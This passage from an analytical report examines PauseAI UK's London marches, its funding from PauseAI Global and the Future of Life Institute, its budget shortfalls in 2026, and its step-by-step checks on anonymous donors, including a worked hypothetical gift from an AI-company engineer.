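| 500, Pull the Plug's count for the whole day | 33 months | about 9 months |

The figure of 500 is the least suitable starting point because it includes people who came only for the assembly. The figure of 150 would be the fairest if everyone in November came for PauseAI, but nobody has shown that. Starting from 300 gives five to nine months, so Miller's seven months still looks reasonable as a rough average. But the news in September brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. One such jump could explain the whole increase, and it would be little help in predicting the next march.

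The November turnout also helps to show how many of those sign-ups became active. If there were at least 20,000 sign-ups and about 1,000 marchers, at most about 5% of the people who signed up marched. The true share must be lower, because some marchers had surely been members for longer.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug held another March Against the Machines along the same route. Mills reports that Pull the Plug organised it with Extinction Rebellion and that hundreds came. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, names both groups among those taking part. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered a choice of blocs to march with, such as climate, trade union or student, but none for AI safety, and it did not mention PauseAI.

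PauseAI UK therefore does not seem to have been an official partner, though its members may well have attended. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited any organisation or individual concerned about AI. There is no evidence that the two groups had fallen out. PauseAI UK had just held a big march, and organising a second within a fortnight would have been a lot to ask of the same volunteers.

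## How the work is paid for and donors are checked

Until the end of June 2026, most of the money for PauseAI's work in London came through PauseAI Global's Dutch foundation. PauseAI UK now has to raise its own budget of about £100,000 a year. Nobody appears to have published a separate budget for London, so it's unclear how much of the £100,000 pays for London events rather than lobbying or groups in other cities.

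PauseAI and PauseAI UK have separate donation pages, which matters to supporters who want to fund London. PauseAI's main donation page lists the Dutch foundation's bank details. Money sent there can support national and local chapters, but it can also cover Global's software, advertising or legal costs. Gifts to the foundation can be tax-deductible in the Netherlands. PauseAI UK has a Donor Prospectus that sets out its expenses and projected costs. It is not a registered charity because it engages in political activity.

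Some London activity doesn't appear in PauseAI UK's budget. For the September 2026 PauseCon, which Global hosted, PauseAI offered 70 beds for three nights. At an illustrative £40 per bed per night, they would cost £8,400, about what PauseAI UK spends in a month.

Global also gives small sums directly to volunteers. In a Christmas appeal, PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten people €175 a month throughout 2026, with any surplus going to microgrants for volunteers' projects. Volunteers anywhere could apply for a stipend, but there is no public record of whether anyone in London got one.

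### Where Global's money came from

In September 2025, PauseAI announced a donation from the Future of Life Institute, calling it a "significant boost to our funds" but not giving the amount. At the same time, it advertised four paid jobs, including leader of the UK chapter. Miller's pay probably started about two months later, so the institute's money probably helped to pay him.

Global had much less money before that. According to an older plan, PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank and very low costs, because nearly everyone worked for free. It also had a Google grant of $10,000 a month in advertising. Global's other income comes from smaller donations, grants and merchandise. Occasionally a supporter pays for something specific. For example, Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who had been to the first PauseCon in London, funded the next one in Brussels.

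The Future of Life Institute has also supported PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's organisation. Its grant page for the group, published in May 2026, lists a recommended $200,000. That money is separate from the donation to Global, and none of it was meant for London.

Global's reported income is hard to reconcile with what its leaders say about its budget. Its reported donations total about €715,000, or roughly $820,000 at $1.15 to the euro, but in June 2026 Fournes said that PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. The second figure seems to be money spent, so some of the $220,000 difference could have been in the bank. Global then had about four months of runway, which would be $100,000 at the $300,000 a year it said it needed to survive. The public figures don't explain the remaining $120,000 or so. Global may have been spending more than $300,000 a year, in which case four months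 of runway was a larger sum, or the two totals may cover different dates.

The Dutch foundation's first financial period ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and PauseAI promised an annual report within six months, by the end of June 2026. No report appears to have been published yet. Anyone considering a large gift to Global would have good reason to ask for it, since it would cover most of the years in question and should include the Future of Life Institute's donation if the money arrived in 2025.

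### Global's own shortfall

Global could not have supported PauseAI UK for much longer anyway, because its own money was due to run out in October 2026. It published three funding levels, each with different consequences for Britain.

| Global's income per year | What Global would do | What it could mean for London |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Keep the executive team and run two PauseCons a year at their current size | Training, but little or no money for PauseAI UK |
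| About $1 million | Hire directors for operations, policy and fundraising, and two more regional organisers | Some support for existing chapters |
| About $3.5 million | Hire five regional organisers instead of two, and run paid campaigns | Possibly senior lobbying staff in the UK, and roughly ten times the chapter support |

Global needs much more money to survive than it used to. In the older plan, it expected to hire an organising director even if it received nothing beyond its €90,000. By 2026 it had a professional executive team, which it couldn't keep without $300,000 a year. That team may well achieve more than the volunteers did, but Global now needs a big donor every year, as its leaders admit. They want a fundraising director so that Global is "never again one grant away from closing".

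It is also a little odd that the $1 million plan includes a policy director, because Global had advertised for one in September 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's money arrived. Either nobody took the job or Global could not keep the post going.

A commenter on the EA Forum asked whether Global had told its organisers that the money might run out in October. This matters in London too, because a volunteer planning a spring event around Global's trainers or software would want to know whether they will still be available.

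### PauseAI UK's first months of fundraising

When Miller published *One Year of PauseAI UK* on 5 June 2026, PauseAI UK had less than four weeks of funding left. In a later comment, Miller said that individuals had given about £5,000 since the post went up.

PauseAI UK then launched an appeal for salaries and core costs on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. In the appeal, it reported receiving around £13,000 from individual donors and members in two months. Pledges on Manifund go through only if a project reaches its minimum goal and gets approval.

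At £100,000 a year, PauseAI UK spends about £8,300 a month, so £13,000 would last just under seven weeks. Donations at the same rate would total £78,000 a year, leaving a £22,000 gap. That would be a good result for a group that had only just started asking. But the first two months of an appeal are probably the easiest, because the people most likely to give hear about it first and many will give only once.

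PauseAI UK nevertheless said it had around three months of runway "at our minimal expenditure". Three months at the normal rate would cost £25,000. If the £13,000 was all it had, minimal spending must have been about £4,300 a month, roughly half the usual level, but it may have had other money. Donors should ask what the minimal budget leaves out, because halving the director's pay would be more serious than cancelling a conference.

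The appeal probably dates from the summer, so three months of funding would have lasted PauseAI UK until about October or November. Global was due to run out of money at almost the same time, so neither could count on the other for funding.

### Did the September publicity help?

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk that began after Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September and grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Foot did not say whether any of the people who then signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign gave money.

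Sign-ups alone would not have solved the problem. If there were 20,000 and 1% of them gave £20 each, that would raise £4,000, enough for two weeks. Regular giving would help far more, since 833 people, about 4% of 20,000, could cover the whole £100,000 by paying £10 a month. PauseAI France, which Global calls its first self-sustaining chapter, has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. A hundred members paying £10 a month would bring in £12,000 a year, so the French chapter presumably charges more or has larger donors as well.

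Neither Global nor PauseAI UK appears to have announced a large new grant since October or said that it was closing. Both may have received unannounced money, especially from donors who wanted to stay anonymous. PauseAI UK could still organise a big march in late November, but this is weak evidence about its finances because volunteers can do much of the work.

Miller expects PauseAI to continue in some form without funding. He thinks donors should ask how much bigger the protests would be with their money, or whether another group could do more with it. This seems the right comparison, but it makes the first £50,000 hard to value. That money might buy most of what PauseAI UK does if Miller and da Rui would otherwise have to find other work, but it buys less than it appears to if they would do the same jobs unpaid.

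### Why some donors stay anonymous

Much of the money available to PauseAI UK came on the condition that the donors not be named publicly. Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but says that PauseAI UK urgently needs to hire people and can't be choosy.

The donors have some good reasons to stay anonymous. Employees of AI companies may fear retaliation from their employers. People who also fund political candidates may worry that the industry's campaign groups will target those candidates in revenge. Others support think tanks that don't want to be linked to street protests. Some donors don't want other non-profits asking them for money, and some value their privacy.

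PauseAI UK risks becoming a front for somebody else's interests, and Miller lists several possibilities. An investor in one AI company might want protests against its competitors, and an AI company might want regulations that suit it. Someone betting against AI shares could profit from a campaign for a pause, but so could someone betting on them, if warnings about AI's power make the technology sound more valuable. A foreign government might want to hold British AI back.

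PauseAI UK promises to keep donors anonymous to the public, but it knows who they are. Miller points out that if it claimed not to know its donors, and so to be unable to try to please them, nobody could verify the claim. Even the board would have to take the director's word for it. It would also be illegal to accept money from people under sanctions, which is hard to avoid without knowing who the donors are.

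### The checks, step by step

1. Anyone giving more than £1,000 must provide a name, an email address and a country of residence. PauseAI UK checks whether the person is under sanctions, is politically exposed (usually because of a senior public position) or is notorious for some other reason.
2. Anyone giving more than £10,000 must also state their nationality, the name on the account and where the money came from. They must say whether they are acting for, or funded by, a third party or foreign power, whether they will remain solvent after the gift, and whether they have major financial interests related to AI. They need not declare broad investments such as index funds.
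3. The board uses this information to decide whether PauseAI UK should accept the money.
4. If the donor has a major financial interest in AI, the board must ensure that the gift comes without restrictions. PauseAI UK will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy.

Roughly the same rules apply to donor advisers, who recommend where other people should give. Miller reasons that an adviser with enough influence can nearly always get somebody to fund a group they favour, so a recommendation from a bad actor is about as worrying as a donation from one. PauseAI UK asks advisers for basic information, and its board decides whether to accept the gifts they recommend.

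The lower threshold is meant to catch donors who split a large gift into smaller ones. Four gifts of £5,000 would each trigger the first set of checks, and PauseAI UK could then see that the same person had given £20,000. Eleven gifts of £950 would total £10,450 without triggering any checks. PauseAI UK could catch these too by adding up each person's gifts over a year, whatever their size.

Miller's broader reply to the suspicion is that anyone can come to an event and meet the volunteers, almost none of whom will ever earn anything from PauseAI. He also thinks giving to PauseAI UK would be a very poor way to make money. Both points are persuasive about the volunteers' motives, but less so about the donors'. A donor who wanted to hurt Google DeepMind in 2025 could have paid for more of the protests PauseAI UK was already holding outside the company's office, without corrupting anyone. Still,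 PauseAI UK's February 2026 demands were aimed mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence that no single company's rivals were setting its agenda.

### A £20,000 gift from inside an AI company

Suppose an engineer at an AI company, who owns £300,000 of its shares, offers PauseAI UK £20,000, a fifth of its annual budget and more than it raised in those first two months. Some supporters would object to taking the money at all, and Elmore's view that working on this technology is a personal moral wrong supports that objection. Miller disagrees. He thinks some jobs at AI companies may be useful overall and sees no reason to stop somebody with good motives from helping.

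The gift is above £10,000, so the engineer would have to answer all the questions and declare the shares. The shares would probably not disqualify the gift. A real pause could make them worth much less, which suggests the engineer is sincere. But the engineer would also gain if PauseAI UK spent the next year attacking only the employer's competitors, and under the policy, the board should watch for this kind of interest. The board would probably accept the money without restrictions and keep the name private.

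Then suppose that three months later the engineer suggests holding the next protest outside a rival's office. Any volunteer could make the same suggestion, and it might be a good one. But under the policy, PauseAI UK must return the money if this donor tries to influence strategy, and by then it might not have it. At £8,300 a month, £20,000 lasts about ten weeks. The threat to return a gift is believable only if PauseAI UK can afford to do it. The board could keep large gifts from donors with AI interests in reserve for a few months, but this would be hard for an organisation so short of cash.

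It would also help to agree in advance who judges such a case. Miller's salary may depend on the gift, so it would be better if the other three board members decided without him.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Nobody outside PauseAI UK can tell who its anonymous donors are, whether they answered its questions truthfully, whether the board has ever refused a gift, or how much of its income comes from its largest donor. That last figure probably matters most, because if one donor provided half the budget, everyone involved would know that losing that donor could force PauseAI UK to lay people off.

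Donors' anonymity also causes problems for PauseAI UK. Miller worries that secret donors make a pause look like a radical idea, when PauseAI wants it to seem like common sense. He also can't safely say who has refused to give, because there are so few likely donors that people could identify the anonymous ones by elimination. This makes it harder to get fundraising advice, since advisers first want to know who he has already asked.

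PauseAI UK could publish the largest donor's share of its income, the total given by people with major AI investments and the number of gifts the board has turned down. Because it has so few donors, it might have to round the figures or publish them only once a year to avoid identifying anyone. It has promised to announce any changes to its donor policy on its website before they take effect.
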